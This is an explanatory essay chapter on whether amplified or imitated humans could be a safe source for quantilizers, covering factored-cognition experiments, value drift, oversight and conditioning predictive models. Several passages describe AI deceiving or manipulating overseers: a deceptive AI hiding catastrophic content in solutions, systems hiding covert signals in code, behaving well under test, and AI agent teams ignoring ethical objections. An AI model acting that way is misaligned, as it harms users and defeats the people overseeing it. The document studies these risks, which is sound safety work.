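To reach this method from arithmetic, the copies would have to invent derivatives, extend them to millions of dimensions, see why second derivatives help and then find a way to avoid computing most of them. Yudkowsky chose the example because it has no simple human metaphor. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no similar metaphor that would let someone who didn't really understand calculus use this method in a design. He expected the copies to succeed only by blindly running a program smarter than they were, which he compared to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

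Christiano saw this as a disagreement about whether people can break cognitive work into parts, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would settle it. He thought people can distribute any work they can formalize, and that intuition only gets them faster to conclusions they could also reach by following the formal rules.

The formula above partly supports him. One person can compute the first gradient, another can compute the second, and someone else can subtract and divide, even if none of them knows what a neural network is. But this only shows that people can divide the work of applying the formula, and Yudkowsky had asked how anyone would come up with it.

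Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for an unlimited time. He didn't consider this a serious problem, because he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. Yudkowsky was less sure, and compared the person to a neural network that plays Go. Running the network for longer might improve its moves for a while, but if they stop improving, running it even longer won't help. Wins and losses could show which moves are better, but that information comes from outside the network.

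Extra time can therefore achieve much more on some tasks than on others. If a proof exists and the person can recognize a valid one, they can find it given unlimited time, if only by checking all possible proofs in order of length. If nothing can confirm the answer, more time only brings the person closer to a settled opinion, which may be wrong.

A source made of perfect copies doesn't need the one-day limit, which was set because researchers can't collect enough training data from people working for a month each. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty and could do "nice things". If designers can choose any counterfactual, they should give the copies long careers, although those may be much harder for a model to predict.

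### Experiments with short turns

Ought researched factored cognition, the idea that people can accomplish complex thinking by splitting it into small, self-contained tasks. As part of this research, it tested whether people could solve problems in very short turns. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes one experiment, run from September to November 2018, in which 103 programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a working program. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed over to someone new.

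The programmers started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays averaged 72 minutes per problem, so people working alone would probably have solved many more in the same time. But the work was unevenly spread, with only 25 problems reaching more than five people, and there was no solo group for a rigorous comparison.

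The longest relay had 41 people, who made substantial progress but never solved their problem, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found within a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read. This person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

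The simple model of reading time would predict this result. The experiment is also a weak test of what Hugh and his copies could do, since the volunteers were new to this way of working and most played only a few rounds. Goldhaber thought the experiment allowed few conclusions about factored cognition, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the failures.

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together judge its conclusion. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with quotes, or with smaller claims, each with its own quotes. A second expert added quotes as rebuttals. Judges who hadn't read the review rated single steps, and the argument passed only if all its steps did. Ought collected 2,722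 judgments on 49 claims, of which 24 were true.

| Argument | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim with quotes | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim with smaller claims and quotes | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51 percent, and the judges did better than that, but not by much. The results also make the method look better than it is, because Ought picked the cutoffs for accepting a step after seeing the data. With other cutoffs, the accuracy fell as low as 55 percent. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the data don't show whether the extra layer of smaller claims made a real difference.

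Some of the errors came from lost context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes included the words "rich kids" and "brats", which sound like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for that was scattered through the review, so no short quote could convey it.

When every step must pass, longer true arguments are more likely to be rejected. The most detailed arguments had about four steps on average, and 42 percent of the true ones passed. If the steps were independent, each step in a true argument would have passed about 81 percent of the time. At that rate, a true argument with 40 steps would pass about once in 4,000 tries. To handle a long project, the judges would need to be far more reliable or able to correct their mistakes.

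In 2018 Christiano expected that within a year or two there would be good demonstrations of people breaking tasks like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces. When a reader asked about this two years later, Christiano described reasonable progress on easier questions, such as physics problems, but said it was much slower than he had hoped.

Very short turns can be enough when someone else has already divided up the task, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. For open-ended projects, a participant in a more recent discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed that most tasks could be split into eight-hour pieces, 48 times as long as a turn in the relay. If the guess is right, Ought's programmers may have failed mainly because their turns were too short.

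### Speed, quality and the single insight

Carey favored research on imitating human reasoning because imitation is safe in theory. The drawback, for Carey, is that such systems can basically provide only speed superintelligence, which thinks as a person does but much faster, and not quality superintelligence, which has thoughts that a person wouldn't reach at any speed.

More time and more copies fit Carey's description well. More capable people think better, but only within the human range. AI assistants might take the source beyond that range, but its most important ideas would then no longer come from a human.

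Speed should help least when a task depends on a single idea that can't be broken into useful parts. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* proposes the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, famous for flashes of insight, as a test. According to the post, people can verify his results by explicit reasoning, but they probably could not reproduce the intuitions behind them that way.

One of its examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to the right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length.

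The original question needs no insight at all. Setting the two sums equal gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2,

so 451 people could each take one value of n and check whether the right side is a perfect square. One of them would find n = 288 and x = 204. The general solution is harder, but it also comes apart. With m = 2n + 1 and y = 2x, the equation becomes

m² − 2y² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians have long solved with continued fractions. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argued that an experienced mathematician could see the connection within a minute, and that Ramanujan's flashes of insight depended on long practice. The commenter also said that Ramanujan had written down his observation about 1729, the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways, before he mentioned it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy.

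So even a famous flash of insight may have parts that slower people could find one at a time. For indivisible ideas, Christiano suggested a brute-force search, in which many copies propose ideas and others evaluate them. If one attempt produces the idea with probability p, about 3/p independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of finding it, so an idea that comes once in a million attempts requires about three million. If the person would never have the idea, no number of copies is enough, and Carey's objection holds for such tasks.

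A search like this also does little for a quantilizer, because it only selects more strictly from ordinary human attempts. Years of study can do more, because they raise p. A beginner might need millions of attempts to think of Pell's equation, while someone who has worked with it for years may need only one.

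## Whether amplified humans would remain a safe source

Even if amplified people can solve hard tasks, a quantilizer can use them as a source only if c_A, the chance that one sample causes a catastrophe, stays low. The usual argument that it will has three steps:

1. This person is safe.
2. Amplification preserves whatever makes the person safe.
3. Therefore the amplified person is safe.

The argument is most convincing when the copies are again assumed to be perfect. Yudkowsky doubted most of Christiano's plan, but in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* he agreed that an exact imitation of a person would be exactly as well aligned as the person, with the same good intentions. He contrasted this with training a system to write a program that solves Rubik's Cube. The trainers can easily check that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such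 as sending hidden phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add the signals, because the programmer wouldn't.

Yudkowsky also accepted that some real people are safe enough to start with. He was fairly comfortable with someone giving Christiano the keys to the universe, expecting him to hand them back later. But a quantilizer may need more than this kind of trust, because someone who deserves it could still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something terrible with so much power. In the earlier table, a c_A that high made the guarantee a hundred times worse than the one for ordinary people.

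### A million years of Bob

A commenter in an online discussion between Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, illustrated the argument with Bob, a smart man whom people trust to want the best for humanity. Suppose engineers copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster. If someone will build a dangerous AI in one year, Bob has a million subjective years to work out how to prevent the disaster and tell everyone else what to do. The commenter compared this to overclocking a computer, because it speeds up a system people already trust and is supposed to change nothing else.

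Hubinger thought a truly amplified Bob would very likely be safe, and also superhuman, though probably not fully competitive with other AI systems. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about errors in copying Bob, but he added that sufficiently extreme uses would break even a faithful copy, because they would break the real Bob too. He expected HCH to fail long before that point.

Cole Wyeth gives a reason to trust Bob in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Wyeth is confident that a digital copy of a psychologically normal person would care at least a little about the original, and would protect the original even if the copy became more powerful than everyone else. He makes an exception for extreme treatment, such as running the copy 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. Bob would run a hundred times faster than that copy. If Bob asked someone outside a question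 and they took a minute to answer, he would wait almost two years, so he would need company that runs at his speed. A quantilizer also needs more than a copy that cares about the original, because such a copy could protect that one person and harm many others.

Bob could also change gradually, without any breakdown. Wyeth expects a copy to drift from the original over time unless someone prevents it. In *A world of competing human emulations*, a discussion of his post, he pointed out that people usually endorse past changes in their values. A commenter replied that this is mostly a tautology, since people judge those changes by the values they have now. The commenter could easily imagine being horrified by a future self after a few hundred years of drift.

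Even a tiny yearly risk matters over such a long life. Suppose that in any year there is a one-in-a-million chance that Bob's values go permanently wrong. Over a 40-year career, the total risk is about 1 in 25,000, and nobody who knew Bob would have any reason to suspect it. Over a million years, it is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The yearly risk would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the total risk below one in a billion. This calculation assumes Bob never recovers. If companions noticed the change and talked him out of it, the risk would accumulate much more slowly, but other copies of Bob might develop the same problem at the same time.

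So designers shouldn't give Bob more time than the task requires. If he can learn what he needs in 40 years, the remaining 999,960 years add little to s_A but a lot to c_A.

### Human safety problems

Machine-learned systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that human values probably have the same weaknesses, which he calls human safety problems. He compares a person to a badly designed AI that has passed its safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. In strange enough situations, a person's moral reactions may be close to random.

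One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures who seem sentient. May the player turn it off? Does it help to save the game first, if nobody plans to run it again? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game? People's gut reactions developed in a world without such cases, so there is little reason to trust them here. Leaving the game on forever isn't a safe default either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Bob would face a similar question almost immediately if his work involved starting copies of himself and ending them a day later.

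Wei Dai also worries about arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Someone who spends thousands of years looking for convincing moral arguments might find ones that exploit flaws in human judgment, much as a maximizer finds the flaws in its utility function.

People disagreed about which part of a person is unreliable. One commenter considered reflection the dangerous part and instinct the safety check, as when someone's theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people but they feel instinctively that this is wrong. Wei Dai answered that each can check the other, but he doubted this would be enough against strong optimization. Another researcher thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because explicit human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones people evolved in. This is some evidence that Bob could adapt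 to a new situation. But people have usually had generations to adjust, and they could learn from each other's mistakes.

Idealization might even make people safer than they are now. Wei Dai suggests placing the copy in a familiar, supportive virtual environment with other people for company, where no powerful outsider can manipulate it. A copy who is never frightened or rushed might make fewer terrible decisions than the original, which could make c_A lower than c.

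Such a shelter would cause its own problems. The copy might conclude that it is living in a simulation and behave differently, or care more about its own simulated life than about the person it came from. It would also have to judge outside events from a distance. The researcher who defended human reasoning said that real people who were present would often be more trustworthy than idealized people reasoning from afar.

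### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

A copy that lives for only one day has little time to drift. But if thousands of these copies work on a project together, perhaps none of them understands what the project is doing.

In conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano described people who each live for a single day and route questions to one another by phone number, without anyone seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle argued that following the rules is not the same as understanding Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. If so, a system's properties can differ from those of its parts, and a system made up of well-intentioned people can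 lack good intentions.

His explanation is that people can apply their values only to things they understand. The person in the room can't order a favorite dish in Chinese, because they can't recognize anything on the slips of paper as food. Similarly, a kind person who carries out one step of a huge computation can't tell whether the result will help people or hurt them. Letting the person break the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to break them.

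Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument had never assumed they do. In his view, specific optimization pressures inside a system make it dangerous. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. If he is right, a bureaucracy can be safe even when nobody in it sees the whole, as long as nothing in it is searching for harmful plans. But someone would have to design its procedures and know which kinds of optimization to avoid.

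Teams of AI agents provide some evidence about what happens when workers divide up a project. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams built from the same model. The tasks set a business goal against ethics, for example by asking for a plan to increase a bank's profits. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters gave the teams' consulting proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, contributed without considering the ethics of the plan. When other agents objected by email, their teammates ignored them and then stopped writing to them.

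With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings but remained as large as before in the third, a news recommendation task. OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap, in one case because the single agents also scored low on ethics. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites this study and others as evidence that alignment "does not compose", but concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The results are therefore weaker evidence about copies of Bob, who is trustworthy by assumption, than about teams of current AI systems.

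Organizations can also be more reliable than their members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human institutions separate duties partly because they don't assume that everyone in them has the right goals. The paper applies the same idea to AI agents, so the agents that check work see different information than the agents that produce it. Software enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on the agents following instructions. The paper describes safety-relevant results from 474 projects, all small writing or curation tasks.

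Copies of Bob could have similar checks. In the earlier example of forty software changes that together expose a power grid to a blackout, one copy's job could be to examine the combined effect. This works if a single person can understand the whole plan in the time available. Yudkowsky's objection is about plans that nobody in the organization can understand, and more reviewers wouldn't help with those.

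### Greater ability to do harm

Amplification can also make a catastrophe more likely without changing the person's character at all. For a person to cause a disaster deliberately, they have to be willing to do it and also have the means. Suppose one person in a thousand would do something catastrophic if they had enormous power, but an ordinary person has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting that much power. If the two are independent, then

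c = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

If amplification then gives everyone the means, the catastrophe probability rises to one in a thousand, although nobody has become any worse. The probabilities before and after amplification are those in the first and last rows of the earlier table.

In the discussion of Wyeth's post, a commenter argued that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history. Another feared that some people would be an existential threat even if copied flawlessly. Wyeth suggested copying more than ten people, so that the decent ones could band together against any dangerous ones. Wei Dai found careful selection somewhat acceptable but a lot scarier than his own preferred plan, partly because power corrupts. If he is right about that, gaining power would make the copies more willing to do harm as well as more able to.

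An amplified person could also cause a disaster by accident. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that even aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant point out that a person with access to many copies could easily use that computing power for a brute-force search that runs into Goodhart's law. To prevent this, the person needs not only good intentions but also the knowledge of how to divide up a problem without starting a dangerous search.

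Suppose Bob asks a million copies for one plan each, has other copies rate the plans, and adopts the one with the highest rating. If each plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful in a way that impresses the raters, there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that at least one of the million is such a plan, and it will tend to be rated highest. Bob has built a strong optimizer for his own approval. A quantilizer that uses Bob as its source can't undo this with a mild choice of q, because the extreme selection has already happened inside the source. Christiano suggested this kind of search for ideas that nobody can break into parts.

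The danger is greater if Bob writes software that is smarter than he is. Yudkowsky thought that a system trained to win the approval of the people in it would by default learn to manipulate them if it were much smarter than they are. Wyeth would let a copy write tools that work for reasons the copy understands, and distinguishes these from huge machine-learned systems that nobody understands. Limiting the source to such tools would make it safer, but it might solve fewer tasks.

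### No track record

We have a lot of evidence about how ordinary humans behave. About eight billion people are alive today, and none of them has wiped out humanity. We have almost no evidence about how people would behave after living for a thousand years or working with a million copies of themselves.

A standard calculation shows how much testing it would take to make up for this. If each trial causes a catastrophe with probability c, the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − c)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on c is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

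(1 − c)ⁿ = 0.05, so c ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is where the earlier figure of three billion trials for a risk of one in a billion comes from.

For the eight billion people alive today, the formula gives a bound of about 4 in ten billion per person so far. That record is impressive, even though no one would have survived to observe a failure. But most of these people had no means of destroying the world, so the record provides very little evidence about what they would do if they had them.

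A designer who only wants to improve on ordinary humans needs fewer trials. In the earlier table, the bound for ordinary humans was one in a thousand. An amplified source that succeeds once in a hundred samples has a better bound if c_A is below 10⁻⁵. Showing this would take 300,000 trials without a catastrophe. If each trial is a 40-year career, that is 12 million years of simulated work, and the testers would have to contain the damage from any trial that went wrong.

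The trials would also have to resemble real use. If Bob fails only in a situation that none of the trials include, he will pass all of them. He might also behave better during a trial because he knows he is being tested. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about machine-learned systems, which may behave well until a failure would do the most damage.

They illustrate the limits of testing with a program that should print only ones, where a single zero is a catastrophe. Some programs print ones for a very long time before they print a zero. The longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of the program's length, so in the worst case no practical amount of watching is enough. Testing is much more promising for Bob than for an arbitrary program, because people know a lot about human psychology and can ask him what he is thinking. However, most of that knowledge also comes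 from ordinary lives.

### Reusing the record of ordinary people

If amplified people don't behave too differently from ordinary people, designers may be able to use the record of ordinary people to estimate the risk from amplified ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for a safe policy and a new, untested one. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action, so D and A are both policies.

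The method relies on an identity that expresses the expected harm under A in terms of actions drawn from D:

Σ A(a)h(a) = Σ D(a) × [A(a)/D(a)] × h(a).

A(a)/D(a) is the likelihood ratio. If an action is three times as likely under A as under D, each recorded instance of it counts three times. This gives an estimate, before anyone uses A, of how much harm it would do.

The obvious next step would be to estimate the harm of many candidate policies and choose the most ambitious one that looks safe. But this tends to pick candidates that look safer than they are, because the data happen to understate their harm. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by using a single family of policies between D and A. They cap the likelihood ratios at a number β, which makes the probability of each action proportional to

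min(A(a), βD(a)).

The policy is almost the same as D when β is very small and almost the same as A when β is very large. The method starts near D and raises β in steps. At each step, it calculates the weighted average harm in the data, including one imaginary observation with the worst possible harm and the largest possible weight. It stops before this average exceeds the user's risk limit, α. The expected harm of the chosen policy is at most α plus a correction, which is small if replacing one data point would barely change β.

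The imaginary observation makes large likelihood ratios very expensive. Suppose there are n records of ordinary people, none of them harmful, and the largest likelihood ratio is K. The ratios average about 1, so the real records have a total weight of about n. If the worst possible harm is 1, the policy passes when

K/(n + K) ≤ α,

which requires n to be at least about K/α.

If the largest ratio is 10, the designers need about a thousand records for a risk limit of 1 percent and ten billion for a limit of one in a billion. In the earlier 40-step example, checking each step made successful plans about a trillion times more likely, so even a 1 percent limit would require about 10¹⁴ records.

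With only a million records, the method would have to keep the largest ratio below about 10,000. An ordinary person completes the 40-step plan about once in a trillion tries, so the capped source would succeed at most about once in a hundred million. The cap makes the source safe enough to certify by removing almost all of the improvement amplification was supposed to provide.

The method is more useful when people can tolerate frequent failures. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem resembling biological molecule design. Without the method, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the problem's constraints. With risk limits somewhat above 60 percent, the model did slightly better than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. A limit of one in a billion is far stricter than any in these experiments. In practice, Prinster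 and colleagues estimate the largest weight from samples, so they could miss a very rare action with a huge likelihood ratio.

The calculation also requires the probability of each action under both D and A. Perfect copies of people would give us examples of their actions but not these probabilities, and a plan that an ordinary person produces once in a trillion tries would almost never appear among the examples.

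## Whether a model can predict amplified humans

Designers can't make perfect copies of people, so they would have to train an imitation model. One advantage of such a model over perfect copies is that it gives a probability for every action. But the quantilizer draws its actions from the model, so its guarantee depends on how often the model causes a catastrophe. The model may cause one much more often than the amplified person would.

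Language models can already imitate people well at things people have done many times. A model trained on an author's complete works can match their style so closely that expert readers prefer its imitations to those of trained writers. But nobody has recorded a person thinking for a thousand years or working with a million copies of themselves, so a model has to extrapolate from records of ordinary people to predict what such a person would do.

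### Extending AlphaZero's progress

In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether imitation can extrapolate this far. They were discussing Wyeth's plan to make a person more intelligent without changing the person's values. The person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI, under strict rules about which advice to accept. For example, the person might ask only for proofs of particular statements and check the proofs with software. Engineers record what the person does with this help and train an imitation model on the recordings. The model then takes the person's place and works with a smarter adviser.

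Wyeth estimated a roughly 25 percent chance of catastrophic failure even if everyone did everything right. He later doubted that the plan was workable as it stood, because an adviser can store a huge amount of computation during training, which makes its intelligence hard to limit.

Byrnes objected to the imitation step. He agreed that a model can capture a snapshot of a person, but doubted that it can capture how the person figures out new things over weeks and months. He proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Engineers train AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop. They then train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on the full record of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2500. After that, the transformer gets no more training or practice games. The test is whether it can continue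 the trend until it plays at 3500, far above any human, as AlphaZero would after millions more games.

Byrnes felt strongly that a model can't predict amplified humans. It is easy to train a network to choose the moves that AlphaZero chose at a rating of 2500, but AlphaZero gets from 2500 to 3500 by discovering things that aren't in the record of those moves. He thought human research works the same way. People went from knowing nothing about the design of nanotechnology in 1900 to being somewhat confused about it in 2025, and he didn't expect a model to reach a clear understanding by extending that record.

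Wyeth at first called the claim about AlphaZero "certainly false". When he realized that Byrnes meant future imitation learners as well as current ones, he said it would work if the imitator could use the chess simulator and play about as many games as AlphaZero does. That test is easier than the one Byrnes proposed, which allowed no practice.

Byrnes and Wyeth both thought that AI would need continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. They disagreed about where this ability would come from. Byrnes thought that something has to update the model's weights as it works, and that if those updates serve any goal other than imitation, Wyeth can no longer argue that the result is safe because it imitates a human. For example, if engineers train an AI to play Pac-Man on games by people who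 were all kind to the ghosts, and then let it keep improving its score, it will soon stop being kind to the ghosts.

Wyeth replied that imitation could be the only goal. Humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human would also learn, and in the same way. Byrnes restated this as a search in which engineers write down a large family of learning algorithms that includes the one in a particular person's brain, then use the person's behavior to find it. He agreed that this could work in principle, and Wyeth accepted the description. They still disagree about whether anyone could do it in practice. Byrnes thinks engineers would have to work out how the brain learns and program that directly, while Wyeth sees no fundamental reason why training on behavior couldn't find the algorithm.

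Even if Wyeth is right, imitating a person for 1,000 years remains a problem. Byrnes asked why, on Wyeth's assumptions, one wouldn't simply run a million copies of the imitated person at a hundred times normal speed. Wyeth answered that imitating a human faithfully for 1,000 years might be hard, and that it isn't clear what would count as doing so.

### Learning with frozen weights

Byrnes (2026) developed his argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. In his main example, engineers train a transformer on a million steps of another program learning the video game Breakout. They then freeze the transformer's weights and have it predict what the program would do next.

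An ideal imitator would succeed, because it would consider every possible computer program as an explanation of what it saw, including the learning program itself. A real transformer can only find the closest match among the functions it can compute with fixed weights. To imitate the learning program for millions of steps, it would have to track in its activations everything that program stores by changing its weights. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. He also doubts that engineers could search for the right learning algorithm, because even ambitious searches choose among options that take only about 100 bits to specify, and the source code of a learning algorithm contains far more information.

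Byrnes thinks language models can imitate a typical person both before and after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics. He thinks they can't imitate how the person changes during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to years of work on a field that doesn't exist yet. He accepts that future models might reproduce what a sealed-off group of human geniuses could do in one minute, but he doesn't think they could reproduce what the group would do in 100 years, which is closer to what an amplified source needs.

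Several commenters replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it doesn't have to keep everything in its temporary activity. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a model trained only on text from before the invention of linear algebra reads a linear algebra textbook, without any change to its weights. He predicted that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the book, because each concept depends on others that the model has never learned. He thought its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbook. One commenter thought that further training could teach a model to write explanations that it can use, but nobody had run the experiment.

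Other commenters blamed the transformer's design rather than imitation. A transformer processes each word in a fixed number of layers, which limits how many learning steps it can simulate at once. One commenter trained a small network with a lasting memory to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 steps, and the network kept learning up to step 100. This shows that a model can extend a learning process beyond what it has seen, but the process was very simple and the extension was only a factor of two, while going from a 40-year career to a thousand years is a factor of 25.

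Byrnes is skeptical of published research that seems to show a model learning how to learn by imitating a teacher. If he watches a friend take 20 tries to beat the final opponent in a video game, and then beats it himself in two, he has learned how to win that fight rather than how to learn. A fair test would stop the recording while the teacher is still improving and see whether the student surpasses the teacher. He knew of no result that passed this test.

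The success of AI in mathematics doesn't settle the dispute. When a commenter mentioned a new system for mathematical research, Byrnes pointed out that it used software to check its proofs. Developers also train advanced models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. This training may produce new knowledge, but the system then no longer purely imitates a person.

If Byrnes is right, asking a model for a thousand years of thought would produce something like the work of a present-day person. The source would be about as safe as that person, but s_A would hardly rise. Adding another way of learning could raise s_A, but the person's good character would then be much weaker evidence about c_A.

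### The likeliest author of a brilliant answer

Designers might try to get better answers by asking for them. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a prompt that introduces a good person who wants to accomplish the task and then begins that person's plan. Designers could then change "good" to "good and extremely capable". Jermyn thought this could bring out the best that humans can do, but would also make bad outcomes more likely. The model might write as someone who believes they are good but isn't, or as a well-meaning biologist whose invention unintentionally makes it easier to engineer pandemics.

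The risk increases as the designers ask for more ability. At some point the description no longer fits anyone alive, and the model has to predict what some other author capable of such a good answer would write. In Jermyn's earlier example, that author was a deceptive AI posing as a biologist, and its answer appeared after many draws from the model. If the prompt describes enough ability, the model can imitate such an AI on the first draw.

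The reason is that prompting is also a kind of selection. Let M(a) be the probability that the model gives to a text a, and let p be the total probability of all texts that fit the designers' request. If the model predicts correctly, each text that fits has a new probability of

M(a | request) = M(a)/p,

and all others have a probability of zero. This has the same form as the quantilizer's formula, with p in place of q. A request that only one text in a billion satisfies can make a dangerous text a billion times likelier.

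In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose using a model to predict the most useful things that humans might write. They consider texts written only by humans fairly safe, even when the humans are unusual, but they don't consider texts by AI systems safe. They give the example of asking a model for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely players would have been exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

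A calculation shows how quickly the likeliest author can change. Suppose the chance that a human author solves a task is one in ten billion. The model also gives a one-in-a-million chance that the author is secretly an advanced AI, which would succeed half the time. Given that the text solves the task, the odds that an AI wrote it are

(10⁻⁶ × 0.5)/10⁻¹⁰ = 5,000 to 1.

If one in a hundred of these AIs is deceptive and hides something catastrophic in its solution, about one solution in a hundred is catastrophic, even if no human author would do this.

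Hubinger and colleagues worry most about asking a model for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now. Human researchers are very unlikely to find one that quickly, so the most likely explanation for the text might be that a hostile superintelligence wrote it to manipulate its readers. Even a model that isn't superintelligent could do harm by roughly guessing what such an AI would write. It could make this guess without any hostile AI in its training data, as long as it represents the possibility that one exists.

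In one of their tests, GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model, wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name at the start of the article instead, it gave the name Sophia. This is weak evidence because OpenAI's further training, after the initial training on text, may have made the model more likely to present itself as an AI.

The model may also respond to an impossible request with something harmless and useless. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, it wrote a report that claimed to contain the full solution. But they had only asked for a text that makes this claim, which is much easier to write than one that actually contains a solution.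 Similarly, a text attributed to a thousand-year-old scientist is most likely to be science fiction.

Developers could rule out fiction by labeling every training text with its true date and web address, then asking for a text from a serious source. Asking for a text from the future would make great progress more plausible, but the future may also contain more powerful and more hostile AIs. The same progress would be less plausible in a text dated today. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model might then predict a world where human research is further along, which would be much safer. They also suggest removing from the training data the information that makes the request look implausible, though the model might then predict the removal process.

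The method is safe mainly when it isn't needed, because predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in it but dangerous if they are likely to. To reduce the risk, designers have to find requests that point to capable humans and rule out AI authors.

A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested feeding the model's own work back into its training, so that the work it predicts from a pretty good biologist gradually improves without anyone having to ask for a superhuman one. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly but not very comforting, because there may be a continuous path from a typical human to a very dangerous AI.

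### X-and-only-X

If designers avoid these problems and get a model that resembles the intended person closely but not perfectly, whether it is safe depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky explains this in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* using what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem.

X is something trainers can test, and Y is anything harmful that comes along with it. In the earlier Rubik's Cube example, X is solving the cube, and the hidden phone signals are one possible Y. Countless other Ys are possible, and many are hard to detect, so trainers can't write a test that rules them all out. A team that cares only about X can therefore build its system more easily than a team that also cares about safety.

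Exact imitation avoids the problem completely, in Yudkowsky's view, because it adds nothing that the person wouldn't.

Whether an inexact imitation can be trusted depends on what is known about its errors. If a model is known to differ from Christiano only in being five IQ points less intelligent, Yudkowsky would still trust it not to hide anything in the program. If the model's outputs are close to Christiano's by some numerical measure, he expects the guarantee to disappear quickly, because a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes. If the only evidence is that people can't tell the model from a human, there is no protection against any Y that people can't detect.

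Yudkowsky also expects accurate imitation to be harder than superhuman performance. It is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. An AI that imitated a person perfectly would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its own, and would probably be smarter than the person.

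Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but he didn't think it was plausible, and his plan doesn't depend on it. He would use a smarter system to oversee a weaker one. The overseer would have some access to the weaker system's internal reasoning, perhaps because the two share part of their networks, and could use this to recognize when an action has a hidden harmful purpose. He calls this informed oversight. He would also look for situations where the system is especially likely to cause harm, or for proof that it won't. He considered both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic.

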